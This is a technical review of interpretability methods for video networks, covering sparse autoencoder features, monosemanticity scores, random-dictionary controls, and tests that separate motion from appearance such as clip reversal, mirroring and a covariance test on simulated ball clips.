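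Few of the features correspond to a single action. For each feature, Dokme and Vishwanath took the eight clips that activate it most and counted how many share the most common action template. The average over the top 50 features was 1.36 for the standard SAE and 1.74 for the best variant, where the lowest possible value is 1. The standard SAE is only a little above chance, since eight clips drawn at random from 174 equally common classes would average about 1.15, and slightly more if some classes are more common.

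A feature with low purity can still be meaningful. One feature responded to flat surfaces, a clear concept but not an action, in clips of holding, pushing, pouring and dropping. Similarly, a feature for pushing would be active in several SSv2 classes, since the dataset has separate templates for different ways of pushing. But the figures don't support naming typical features after the action in their top clip.

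### Monosemantic according to which network?

A more general score measures only whether a feature responds to similar things, whatever they are. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, call this monosemanticity. They use an image network to measure the similarity of pairs of images, then average the similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

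Dokme and Vishwanath applied this to clips and found that the scores depended on which network measured similarity. When they used the network that each SAE came from, the VideoMAE features scored about 0.97 and the DINOv2 features about 0.36, which suggested that training on video had produced much more meaningful features. This apparent advantage disappeared when they used CLIP, with both sets of features scoring about 0.68.

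A high score can arise without any selectivity if a network gives all clips similar activations. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate, even though their second coordinates are opposite. If the activations of all clips in VideoMAE share a large component, any selection of clips will score highly. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude more cautiously that the gap comes largely from differences in how the two networks measure similarity. Pach and colleagues had scored CLIP's features with a separate network, DINOv2, so the problem comes from using the same network to produce the features and to score them.

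The score of 0.68 is also hard to interpret without knowing the average CLIP similarity between random clips. The features are hardly selective if random SSv2 clips, most of which show hands and objects on a table, already average 0.65, but quite selective if that average is 0.3.

In addition, the score measures similarity of appearance, which puts motion features at a disadvantage. A feature that responded to everything moving left, whether a cup, a dog or a train, would get a low score from CLIP, much lower than a feature for wooden tables, because it would activate on clips that look very different.

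### Random dictionaries and the case for SAEs

Dokme and Vishwanath also trained an SAE whose decoder stayed at its random initial values, so that each feature had an arbitrary direction and only the encoder could learn. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the action from a weighted sum of the features. Its accuracy was 19.6% with the random decoder and 19.7% with the learned one. The learned decoder reconstructed the activations much better, with an R² of 0.910 against 0.578 when averaged over each clip.

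The probe's accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of whether the learned directions are meaningful. Both SAEs improved on raw DINOv2 activations, which gave 17.4%, but part of the improvement may come from giving the probe 6,144 numbers instead of 768. A second experiment, which used SSv2 action templates as text descriptions to search for clips, also suggests that the number of dimensions matters. The top-ranked clip was a correct match for 4.6% of the descriptions with raw DINOv2 activations, 13.0% with SAE features, and 5.4% with the SAE's reconstruction, which again has 768 numbers. Dokme and Vishwanath take the reconstruction's small gain over raw activations as evidence that the sparse decomposition itself helps, but most of the improvement disappears when the number of dimensions is the same. On Kinetics, the SAE features did worse than the raw activations, at 28.3% against 33.3%.

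*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar controls on language models. When a language model used short descriptions of features to predict when they were active, its accuracy was about 0.90 for normal SAEs and 0.87 for partly random ones. The partly random SAEs also scored close to the normal ones at predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing one fact in the model's output without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

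The closest results come mostly from a version that let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. This limit leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a completely frozen decoder, the scores in one typical setting fell to 0.69 for predicting a concept and 0.55 for changing facts, compared with 0.72 on both for the normal SAE. So random directions do surprisingly well at prediction, but clearly worse at changing what the model does.

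In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Three of four kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, although they reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK, the kind that Dokme and Vishwanath used, recovered 43%. The learned video dictionary's higher R² is therefore evidence that it has adapted to the data, but it doesn't show that its features are the ones the network uses, and features for rare actions would be the easiest to miss.

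The best evidence for SAEs comes from still images. Pach and colleagues found that about 90% of SAE features in CLIP were more monosemantic than the original units, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units, so the advantage doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. They also showed people the top images for two features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. People chose the set with the higher monosemanticity score in 79% of cases, and in 93.5% when the scores were furthest apart. This supports the score as a measure of visual similarity, at least for the images with the highest activation.

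Pach and colleagues also changed single features inside LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. Raising a feature for pencils made the model write about pencils when asked for a love poem, and lowering a feature for knives made it leave the knives out of its description of a picture. A label based only on a chance correlation would probably not predict these effects. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

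No comparable evidence yet shows that SAE features in video networks are more meaningful than single units. The main comparison by Dokme and Vishwanath gives no monosemanticity score for the raw coordinates, and the probe results don't depend on learned directions. A fair test would take the best unit, the best SAE feature and the best feature from an SAE with a random decoder for each action, and score all three on new videos. It would also have to account for the number of candidates searched for each action, which is 6,144 for the SAE but only 768 for the token's coordinates.

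## Separating motion from appearance by altering and pairing videos

Researchers who label single units or fitted directions still have to test whether these respond to motion. This is difficult with ordinary video because an object's movement also changes how the frames look. To help separate motion from appearance, researchers can alter a clip so that its motion changes but its frames stay the same, or compare pairs of clips that share either their appearance or their motion.

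### The coupling problem

Suppose a cup slides across a table from right to left. Unit R is active when a cup is on the right of the picture, and unit L when a cup is on the left, so R is active early in the clip and L late. A later layer or a researcher's classifier that receives both units' activations at every time step can detect that the cup moved left, even though each unit uses only one frame at a time.

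Li and colleagues call this the coupling problem. For any feature that seems to represent movement, an explanation based on static features can fit the same observations.

A single static unit can also match a motion label. When people push something from left to right, the hand is usually to the left of the object, so a unit that responds to a hand on the left of an object would fit this class very well. It would also pass the checks for chance matches, including tests on new videos and other workers' clips, because the arrangement comes from the action rather than a quirk of the dataset.

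A layer trained to predict motion concepts can use appearance even when its labels contain none. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* defines motion concepts as sequences of body poses, without clothing or background. It finds them by clustering the positions of people's joints in short clips, then trains a layer on top of a fixed video network to predict which clusters occur in each video. If a certain swing of the arms occurs only on baseball fields, the layer can predict the swing from the grass.

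### Freezing, shuffling and reversing a clip

For a static feature, let $g(f_t)$ be its activation on frame $f_t$, averaged over all places in the frame. Its average over a clip *V* of *T* frames is

$$A(V)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(f_t)$$

This average depends on which frames the clip contains but not on their order, because a sum is the same in any order. Three simple alterations use this property.

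Unit 88, the invented surfing unit, stayed active when one frame was repeated for the whole clip, so it doesn't need motion. If a unit's activation drops on such a frozen clip, the chosen frame may just not show the object well. To rule this out, one can make a frozen clip from every frame. A static unit's average activation over all these frozen clips equals its average on the moving clip, so a clear difference means that the unit is not static.

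Shuffling keeps all the frames but breaks up the cup's path, so the cup jumps back and forth. A unit whose average changes isn't static. It may respond to smooth movement, to leftward movement, or to the sudden jumps, which are rare in ordinary videos.

Reversing a video flips the direction of each change between neighbouring frames but keeps its size, so it adds no large jumps. If a unit's average activation changes, the unit depends on the order of the frames. But an unchanged average doesn't show that the unit ignores motion, because a unit that responds to speed would have the same average in both versions.

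The table gives the expected results for a clip of a cup sliding left, compared with the unaltered clip.

| Unit responds to | One frame repeated | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cup | About the same | Same | Same |
| Speed in any direction | Zero | Usually higher | Same |
| Leftward movement | Zero | Usually lower | Near zero |
| Sudden jumps | Zero | Higher | Same |

Applying such controls to a whole network tests something different. Li and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2023), who pretrained VideoMAE on shuffled frames and found that a linear probe worked as well on its activations as after normal training. Sun and colleagues took this as evidence that VideoMAE makes little use of temporal information. Li and colleagues object that VideoMAE might have learned temporal concepts that the chosen task didn't require.

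### A push in four versions

Combining reversal with mirroring lets researchers test for particular kinds of motion. For example, they can make three more versions of each SSv2 clip of someone pushing an object from left to right: one mirrored, one reversed in time, and one both mirrored and reversed. In the reversed clip, the hand is still on the left of the object, but it moves left and the object follows, so the push looks like a pull.

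| Version | Side of the hand | Direction of movement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (O) | Left | Right | Push |
| Mirrored (M) | Right | Left | Push |
| Reversed (R) | Left | Left | Pull |
| Mirrored and reversed (MR) | Right | Right | Pull |

For every property, two versions have one value and two have the other. If $a_O$ is a unit's average activation on the original clip, and likewise for the other versions, three contrasts measure how much each property matters:

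$$\text{side}=\tfrac12(a_O+a_R-a_M-a_{MR})$$

$$\text{direction}=\tfrac12(a_O+a_{MR}-a_M-a_R)$$

$$\text{push or pull}=\tfrac12(a_O+a_M-a_R-a_{MR})$$

Reversal doesn't change the average of a static feature, so $a_R=a_O$ and $a_{MR}=a_M$. The direction contrast is then $\tfrac12(a_O+a_M-a_M-a_O)=0$, and the contrast for push or pull is also zero. The side contrast becomes $a_O-a_M$, which can be large. A static unit that responds to a hand on the left therefore gets a high score for side and zero for the other two, however well it matches the label "pushing something from left to right".

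Here are the scores of five invented units:

| Unit responds to | O | M | R | MR | Side | Direction | Push or pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand on the left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rightward movement | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pushing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pushing to the right only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Any movement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

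The last unit responds to motion but scores zero on every measure, so the design can't show that a unit is static. It can only rule that out.

A static unit scores zero for direction on every clip, apart from rounding errors, so one clip with a clearly nonzero score is enough to show that a unit isn't static. Showing that it prefers rightward movement in general takes many clips from many workers. One can average the score for each worker, randomly flip the signs of these averages many times, and see how often the resulting overall average is at least as large as the real one. The usual correction for the number of units also applies.

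Reversing a clip can make a static unit seem sensitive to direction. In many video transformers each token covers two frames, and a unit may depend more on one of them. Suppose it depends only on the earlier frame of each pair. In a 16-frame clip it then uses frames 1, 3, 5 and so on, but in the reversed clip it uses frames 16, 14, 12 and so on. A static unit for position can therefore get a small direction score, about as large as the effect of moving the object by one frame's distance. Showing every frame twice solves this, because each token then contains two copies of the same frame. However, the clip then stutters, and it no longer contains the movement within a token that some units respond to.

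The formula also assumes that a frame has the same effect at any time in the clip. This may not hold near the ends of a clip, or if a unit's response depends on when a frame occurs. For example, a unit might respond to objects on the right only late in the clip. It would get a direction score even though it doesn't compare frames.

Reversed clips can also look unnatural. If someone pushes a box with a fingertip, the reversed clip shows the box following the finger for no visible reason. A network may well be sensitive to this. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video transformer from Meta. Classifiers using the middle layers could tell physically possible from impossible clips with about 85–95% accuracy. The impossible clips included objects that vanish, change shape or suddenly turn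 back.

Both pushes play forwards and both pulls play backwards, so a unit that responds to unnatural playback would score on the push-pull contrast. The direction contrast is safer because each direction has one forward and one reversed clip. To check a possible "pushing" unit, one could repeat the design by filming real pulls and reversing them to make the pushes. A unit for pushing would still prefer the pushes, while a unit for unnatural playback would switch from pulls to pushes.

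Mirroring has a similar effect on the side contrast. It turns right hands into left hands, so a unit with a high score for side might respond to which hand the person uses.

### Pairs that share appearance or motion

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured static and dynamic information in every unit of a layer, without having to choose an action first. They made two kinds of pairs:

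- A *static pair* consists of two copies of a video in the same visual style, one of them with its frames shuffled. The copies share their appearance but not their dynamics.
- A *dynamic pair* consists of the same video in two different styles. An automatic method changes colours, brightness and textures, but leaves the movement as it was.

They averaged each unit's activation over the whole clip, giving one number per video. For each kind of pair, they calculated the Pearson correlation between each unit's averages on the two copies, across all videos. A correlation above 0.5 counts as high.

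| | High correlation on dynamic pairs | Low correlation on dynamic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| High correlation on static pairs | Joint unit | Static unit |
| Low correlation on static pairs | Dynamic unit | Residual unit |

These categories differ from static and temporal features. Shuffling a clip's frames doesn't change a static feature's average over the clip, so the feature's correlation on static pairs is 1. A unit in the dynamic category therefore can't be a static feature, at least if each time step covers one frame. This is good evidence that dynamic units use more than one frame, although they may respond to something other than motion, such as a flashing light.

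But a unit in the static category may still respond to motion. Suppose 70% of the variance in a unit's clip average comes from motion and 30% from appearance, and shuffling removes the motion part. The correlation on static pairs is then $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.55$, which counts as high. A unit that measures speed could also be put in this category, because a fast clip probably contains more change than a slow one even after shuffling.

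The joint category is the hardest to interpret. A unit that responds to the static outline of a hand is unaffected by shuffling the frames, and restyling a video mostly leaves outlines intact. Both correlations are then high, so the unit counts as joint although it ignores motion. Kowal and colleagues use "dynamic" broadly for information from several frames. In the extended version of their paper, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), they acknowledge that shape affects both kinds of pair. Shape and motion can't be separated completely, since seeing an object move also reveals its boundary.

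#### Differences between architectures

For networks trained on Kinetics, the result depended mainly on whether the network had a fast branch. SlowFast, a convolutional network, has a slow branch and a fast branch, both of which take ordinary video. The fast branch takes more frames and passes information to the slow branch. Kowal and colleagues also tested the branches as separate networks, called SlowOnly and FastOnly.

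In the last layer, the single-branch networks, including I3D and the transformers TimeSformer and MViT, had mainly static and joint units. Only FastOnly and the fast branch of SlowFast had a substantial number of dynamic units. This pattern held when Kowal and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to as much as 0.8. In the transformers, dynamic information increased up to about the middle layers and then levelled off or fell slightly. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the way attention mixes information prevents specialized dynamic units from forming.

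It is hard to tell whether the fast branch differs because it takes more frames or because it is smaller. FastOnly takes 32 frames to SlowOnly's 8 and has 0.6 million weights to SlowOnly's 32.5 million. A network as small as FastOnly may have less capacity for details of appearance.

I3D and SlowOnly scored about as high on dynamic information as C2D, a network that combines frames only by pooling. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the 3D networks don't capture sufficiently complex dynamics. C2D's result also shows that a network can score this high without motion filters, perhaps by using shapes that survive the change of style.

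#### Differences between datasets

To compare whole layers, Kowal and colleagues convert the average correlations into shares:

$$\text{share}_F=\frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}}+e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}}+e^{1}}$$

where $S_F$ is the average correlation over all units for pairs of type *F*. The last term stands for pairs of identical videos, whose correlation is 1. The shares are easy to misread as percentages of units. If every unit were a static feature, the static share would still be only 33–42%, assuming that the dynamic correlation is between 0 and 1. The formula can be inverted, so the table also gives the average correlations behind the published shares.

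| Trained on | Network | Static share | Dynamic share | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | SlowOnly | 38.4% | 21.4% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Kinetics | FastOnly | 30.9% | 27.3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Diving48 | SlowOnly | 34.0% | 23.1% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Diving48 | FastOnly | 27.3% | 23.8% | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| SSv2, original paper | SlowOnly | 30.7% | 28.2% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
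| SSv2, original paper | FastOnly | 21.9% | 31.6% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| SSv2, extended version | SlowOnly | 32.6% | 23.6% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| SSv2, extended version | FastOnly | 23.0% | 28.5% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

SlowOnly's units hardly react to shuffling the frames after training on Kinetics, with an average correlation of 0.95. They react more after training on SSv2, whose classes include pairs that differ only in direction. So the same architecture becomes more sensitive to frame order when the labels require it.

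Diving48 contains 48 kinds of dive that may differ by a single rotation or flip. Its creators designed it to require long-term movement, but Kowal and colleagues conclude that SSv2 is better suited to this purpose. The dynamic scores only weakly support that conclusion. In the extended version, SlowOnly's dynamic correlation is 0.38 for both datasets. The static correlations, however, are lower for SSv2 in both versions, especially for FastOnly.

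In a separate experiment that supports the conclusion more directly, Kowal and colleagues trained and tested the same networks on shuffled frames. Compared with normal training, accuracy dropped considerably more on SSv2 than on Kinetics or Diving48. Frame order therefore matters more for predicting the SSv2 labels, regardless of what individual units respond to.

The training method can also change the share of dynamic units, even when the architecture and dataset stay the same. Kowal and colleagues trained a 3D ResNet-50 on SSv2 with StaticDropout, which temporarily switches off some units. The method is more likely to switch off units whose activation changes little when the frames are shuffled.

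| Training | Dynamic units in the last layer | Accuracy on SSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 10.7% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary dropout | 18.2% | 54.6% |
| StaticDropout, 10% of units | 56.9% | 55.2% |
| StaticDropout, 50% of units | 80.0% | 54.0% |

Part of this increase was to be expected, because training penalizes units using almost the same measure that is later used to classify them. But the networks also became much worse at classifying shuffled clips, which is more independent evidence that they had come to depend on order. Accuracy stayed nearly constant, which suggests that a network can perform about equally well on SSv2 with very different mixtures of units.

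### Where direction becomes readable

Joseph and colleagues studied a motion concept in the strict sense, the direction in which a ball moves. They used V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2, which both learn from unlabelled video by predicting hidden patches. VideoMAE v2 predicts the pixels in those patches, while V-JEPA 2 predicts its own representation of them.

The main dataset consists of 392 simulated clips of a single ball seen from above. The ball rolls in one of eight directions at one of seven constant speeds, from 1 to 7 metres per second, with seven random starting positions for each combination. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts about two thirds of a second.

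For each layer, Joseph and colleagues averaged the activations over all patches and trained a linear probe to predict the movement. They represented direction by its sine and cosine, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction. They used cross-validation to test the probe on clips it had not been trained on.

Speed was readable from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network, around layers 7 and 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2 model tested. The largest VideoMAE v2 showed the same pattern. A probe for detecting shuffled videos improved at a similar depth, but probes for counting objects, classifying photographs and naming SSv2 actions did not show the same jump. The change therefore seems related to temporal order, not just to depth.

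At the end of this transition, most single units in V-JEPA 2's feed-forward layers also had a preferred direction of movement. Their activation fell off smoothly on either side of it, and together their preferences covered all 360 degrees. The information about movement direction was spread across many directions in activation space. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to read it, removed the activation-space direction the probe had found, and trained another. They had to repeat this about 40 to 50 times before the direction of movement was no longer readable. Labeling one unit "moving left" would therefore describe only a small part of how the network represents leftward movement.

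#### What a probe can work out for itself

Li and colleagues call these results suggestive but argue that they don't resolve the coupling problem, because the probe could be reading patterns of position. A linear probe computes a weighted sum. If one coordinate contains the ball's early position and another its late position, the probe can subtract one from the other to get the movement, without any single feature representing direction.

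Averaging over all patches makes this harder, because the average of a static feature doesn't depend on the order of the frames. But unordered frames can still reveal direction in this dataset. Every ball starts within two metres of the centre along each axis and travels between 0.6 and 4.4 metres. If only one end of its path lies inside the starting area, the ball must have started there, but if both ends do, either direction is equally possible.

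By a rough calculation from these dimensions, both ends lie inside in about 37% of clips. Even a perfect predictor given unordered frames could therefore reach an R² of only about 0.63 for direction. Static features alone can't explain the reported R² of 0.97 for V-JEPA 2, so the activations must contain some information about order.

That still leaves at least two explanations besides a detector of movement across the clip. One is that each token in V-JEPA 2 covers two frames, so it can contain a short movement from the start. This would be genuine motion information, but from within a single token. The other is that features combine position with time. Suppose a feature multiplies the ball's horizontal position $x_t=x_0+vt$ by the frame number, measured from the middle of the clip. Its average is

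$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-\bar t)\,x_t=v\,\frac{T^2-1}{12}$$

which is proportional to the horizontal velocity *v*. Averaging has turned a feature that never compares two frames into a measure of movement. A transformer has information about the time of each token, so it could in principle compute something like this.

Speed is easier to explain without motion detection. A faster ball covers a longer path, even when the clip is reversed, so the outputs of position detectors averaged over the clip are enough to work out the speed. The same applies to acceleration in a second set of clips, where each ball starts from rest. Joseph and colleagues compare the early appearance of speed to motion processing in the brain, but position detectors are a simpler explanation and would also explain why direction becomes readable later.

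Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for direction on one half of the picture and tested it on the other half. The probe worked much better after the transition than before it. This makes it less likely that the probes for direction depend only on position, because a rule such as "a ball at this spot usually moves right" would not carry over to the other half.

They also blocked attention in the transition layers between tokens that are close together in space or time. When they blocked both, R² fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy on photographs only fell from 33.7% to 33.1%. In those layers, direction apparently depends on neighbouring tokens exchanging information. But classifying a photograph doesn't require knowing exactly where a small ball is, so a probe for the ball's position would have been a better control.

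Adding a reversed copy of every clip to the dataset would be a simple improvement. The ball rolls without friction, so a reversed clip looks natural, unlike a reversed push. Each path would then occur in both directions, and a probe could not determine the direction from the frames without their order. For the constant-speed clips, showing every frame twice would also rule out cues from within a token. A successful probe would still not show whether the network compares frames or combines position with time, or which units do so.

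## A test that static features should not pass

A probe uses a whole layer, but the labels in question apply to single units and directions. Li and colleagues test these one at a time with clips of a white ball on a grey background. They choose the starting positions so that a unit that depends only on the ball's position will, on average, show no relation to its motion. They call this the no-false-positives test.

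The choice of starting positions matters. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), linear probes for the direction of movement scored 98.8% on the video network V-JEPA, but also 97.4% on SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The position in the first time step was enough to predict the direction.

### Why position cancels out

Only the ball's position changes in these clips, so the position of its centre, $(x_t, y_t)$, determines everything in frame *t*. For each time step, Li and colleagues read the activation of a direction *w* at the token that contains the centre of the ball. They call this value $\psi_w(V,t)$ and set it to zero when the centre is off the screen. A direction is static if there is one function *g* such that

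$$\psi_w(V,t)=g(x_t,y_t)$$

for every clip and every time step. The motion property $\tau(V,t)$ is a number such as the ball's speed at time *t*. The test statistic is the covariance of the two within a clip of *T* time steps:

$$C_w(V)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\psi_w(V,t)-\bar\psi_w(V)\big)\big(\tau(V,t)-\bar\tau(V)\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the clip. The property has to vary within the clip, since a ball that rolls at constant speed gives a covariance of zero with speed for any unit.

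In a toy example, a ball moves right along a row of cells, of which only cells 1, 2 and 3 are on the screen. Its speed in three successive frames is 0, 1 and 2 cells per frame, so it is 0, 1 and 3 cells from its start. An invented static unit responds more strongly towards the right of the screen, with an activation of 0 in cell 1, 3 in cell 2 and 6 in cell 3. The table gives the result for six equally common starting cells, three of them off the screen.

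| Start | Cells in the three frames | Activation | Covariance with speed | Correlation with speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| −1 | −1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 6, 0 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 6, 0, 0 | −2 | −0.87 |

The six covariances average zero, although in single clips the unit can look like a detector of fast or slow movement. Its average activation is 1.5 in each of the three frames, so on average it does not rise or fall with the speed. Without the off-screen starts, leaving only starts in cells 1 to 3, the average covariance would be −1, and this static unit would seem to respond more strongly to slow balls.

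A unit whose activation equals the speed whenever the ball is visible has an average covariance of 1/3 on the same six clips, so the test can detect motion.

The last column shows why correlation would not work. Its five defined values average 0.07 instead of zero. Correlation divides each covariance by the spread of the activations in that clip, and this spread depends on which part of the screen the ball crosses, so the positive and negative clips no longer balance. Li and colleagues give a two-frame example in which the average correlation of a static feature is −1/3.

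### The proof in four steps

The general argument holds only if the starting position is independent of the motion and the starting area extends beyond the screen on every side by at least the largest distance any ball travels in that dimension. Some clips then never show the ball, and they have to stay in the set.

1. The deviations of the motion property from its average add up to zero, so the covariance simplifies to

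$$C_w(V)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \psi_w(V,t)\,\big(\tau(V,t)-\bar\tau(V)\big)$$

2. Keep one motion and average over all starting positions. Only the activation depends on the start, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C_w]=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\psi_w(V,t)]\,\big(\tau(t)-\bar\tau\big)$$

3. By time *t*, the ball's movement has shifted the whole starting area by a fixed amount. The shifted area still covers the screen evenly, so the average activation of a static feature is

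$$\mathbb{E}[\psi_w(V,t)]=\frac{1}{A}\iint_{\text{screen}} g(x,y)\,dx\,dy=\mu$$

where *A* is the size of the starting area. This number is the same at every time step.

4. Put μ into the second step. The result is $\frac{\mu}{T}\sum_t(\tau(t)-\bar\tau)=0$.

The average covariance of a static direction is zero for each motion, so it is also zero for any mixture of motions. A direction whose average covariance is not zero therefore can't be static. The proof still holds when any fixed function is applied to the activation, so the test also works for SAE features, which are cut off at zero.

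The guarantee applies to the average over infinitely many clips. With a finite number, Li and colleagues use a t-test, which has a small error rate. They apply the Bonferroni correction for the number of directions but not for the five motion properties. Even so, if every unit in a layer were static, we would expect only about 0.25 false flags, which is negligible compared with the counts below.

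### Which units the test flags

Li and colleagues rendered 3,000 clips of 16 frames each and used five motion properties: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, the size of the acceleration, and the direction as an angle. Because these properties tend to vary together, Li and colleagues generated 4,000 candidate motions and calculated how often to use each one to make the properties almost unrelated. No pair had a covariance above 0.0022.

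The test covered the last layer of four video transformers and of the image network DINOv2. The fine-tuned VideoMAE and TimeSformer had been trained to classify SSv2 actions. The table gives the number of units with a significant covariance for each property.

| Network | Units | Speed | Horizontal velocity | Vertical velocity | Acceleration | Direction | Any property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
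| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 768 | 352 | 359 | 151 | 496 | 89 | 707 (92.1%) |
| VideoMAE | 768 | 6 | 23 | 58 | 515 | 29 | 540 (70.3%) |
| TimeSformer | 768 | 23 | 20 | 63 | 408 | 4 | 426 (55.5%) |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1,024 | 45 | 2 | 4 | 254 | 0 | 294 (28.7%) |
| DINOv2 | 768 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DINOv2 is a good control for position because its tokens can contain plenty of information about where the ball is. None of its units passed, as the proof predicts if the clips were built correctly.

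After fine-tuning, the number of VideoMAE units that covary with speed rose from 6 to 352, and the number that covary with horizontal velocity rose from 23 to 359. Both versions have the same architecture, so the increases come from training. They make sense for a dataset that separates pushes to the left from pushes to the right.

In V-JEPA 2, the test flagged units most often in the middle layers, with 51.3% flagged in layer 5, 83.6% in layer 11 and 28.7% in layer 23, the last. Between layers 5 and 11, the number of units flagged for horizontal velocity rose from 40 to 277. This fits well with the results of a different method. Joseph and colleagues, who used probes, could read the direction of movement reliably only from layers 7 and 8 onwards. They also found that information about physically possible and impossible events peaked in the middle layers and weakened towards the output.

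VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 use tokens that span two frames, so the test can count a unit as temporal even if it responds only to movement within one token. A temporal unit in these models therefore doesn't show that the network compared distant parts of the clip. TimeSformer's tokens cover one frame each, so movement within a token cannot explain its 426 temporal units.

#### Far fewer SAE features

The percentages were much lower for SAE features. Li and colleagues trained their SAEs on ordinary SSv2 clips, and most of the features never respond to a ball on a plain background. The third column counts the features that responded enough for a valid t-test.

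| Network | Features | Testable | Flagged | Share of all | Share of testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 6,144 | 637 | 109 | 1.77% | 17.1% |
| VideoMAE | 6,144 | 571 | 172 | 2.80% | 30.1% |
| TimeSformer | 6,144 | 93 | 13 | 0.21% | 14.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 8,192 | 2,783 | 62 | 0.76% | 2.2% |
| DINOv2 | 6,144 | 597 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The shares of all features, from 0.21% to 2.80%, are weak evidence of how much of an SAE represents motion. Nobody knows how the other 6,051 TimeSformer features would respond to a clip of a moving hand.

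### A trace of motion is enough

Nobody knows in advance which units of a real network respond to motion, so Li and colleagues also built an artificial representation in which they chose the dimensions that carry motion information. Of its 768 dimensions, five carry the motion properties, 100 carry content that stays the same throughout a clip, and 50 depend on the ball's position. All 768 also contain a little noise. They tested directions with different amounts of temporal content, measured as the share of a direction's squared length that lies in the five motion dimensions.

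| Temporal share | Directions flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 200 |
| 0.001% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.0025% | 17 of 20 |
| 0.004% | 20 of 20 |
| 100% | 20 of 20 |

The test is extremely sensitive. A share of 0.004% corresponds to a component about 0.6% as long as the direction itself, and the other 99.996% can be anything.

That changes how one should read the 92.1%. Suppose a layer of 768 units carried all its motion information along a single direction, randomly oriented relative to the units. The units' temporal shares would then average 1/768, or 0.13%, and by a rough calculation 86% of the units would still be above 0.004%. A very high percentage of flagged units is therefore compatible with one motion direction spread across the whole layer. The 86% is only an illustration, because real activations may well be harder to test than artificial ones, as Li and colleagues note.

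The percentage also depends on the number of clips. The t-value of a weak signal grows with the square root of that number, so with 12,000 clips instead of 3,000, the test would detect components half as large and probably flag more units. Even if 99% of a surfing unit's variation came from white water and only 1% from movement, the unit would pass with enough clips. For assigning action labels, the size of the effect would therefore be more useful than the flag.

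An SAE trained on the artificial representation gave cleaner results. The test flagged 8 of its 6,144 features, and these had 58.2% of their squared length in the motion dimensions, compared with 0.3% for the rest. When Li and colleagues repeated this with overlapping motion directions, every flagged feature again had substantial temporal content. But the 0.3% for unflagged features is far above the 0.004% that was enough for the test to flag ordinary directions. Presumably many SAE features are active in too few clips for the test to detect a weak dependence on motion.

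Li and colleagues gave each position term in the artificial data a random sign in every clip, so these terms cancel wherever the ball starts. The artificial data therefore don't test the choice of starting positions. The evidence that these positions work in practice comes from DINOv2.

### Frame counters and untrained networks

Unlike the video transformers, DINOv2 also has no information about a frame's position in the clip and doesn't mix information between frames. Its zero therefore can't show whether a unit that uses frame position or information from other frames, without representing motion, would pass the test.

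A unit that only counts frames can pass the test. In the toy case, suppose a unit has activations of 1, 2 and 3 in the three frames whenever the ball is visible. Because the ball always speeds up, this unit's average covariance with speed is 1/3, the same as for the unit that measures speed. The theorem still holds, because Li and colleagues define a static feature as one that uses neither other frames nor the frame number. By that definition the frame counter isn't static, but it isn't a motion feature either.

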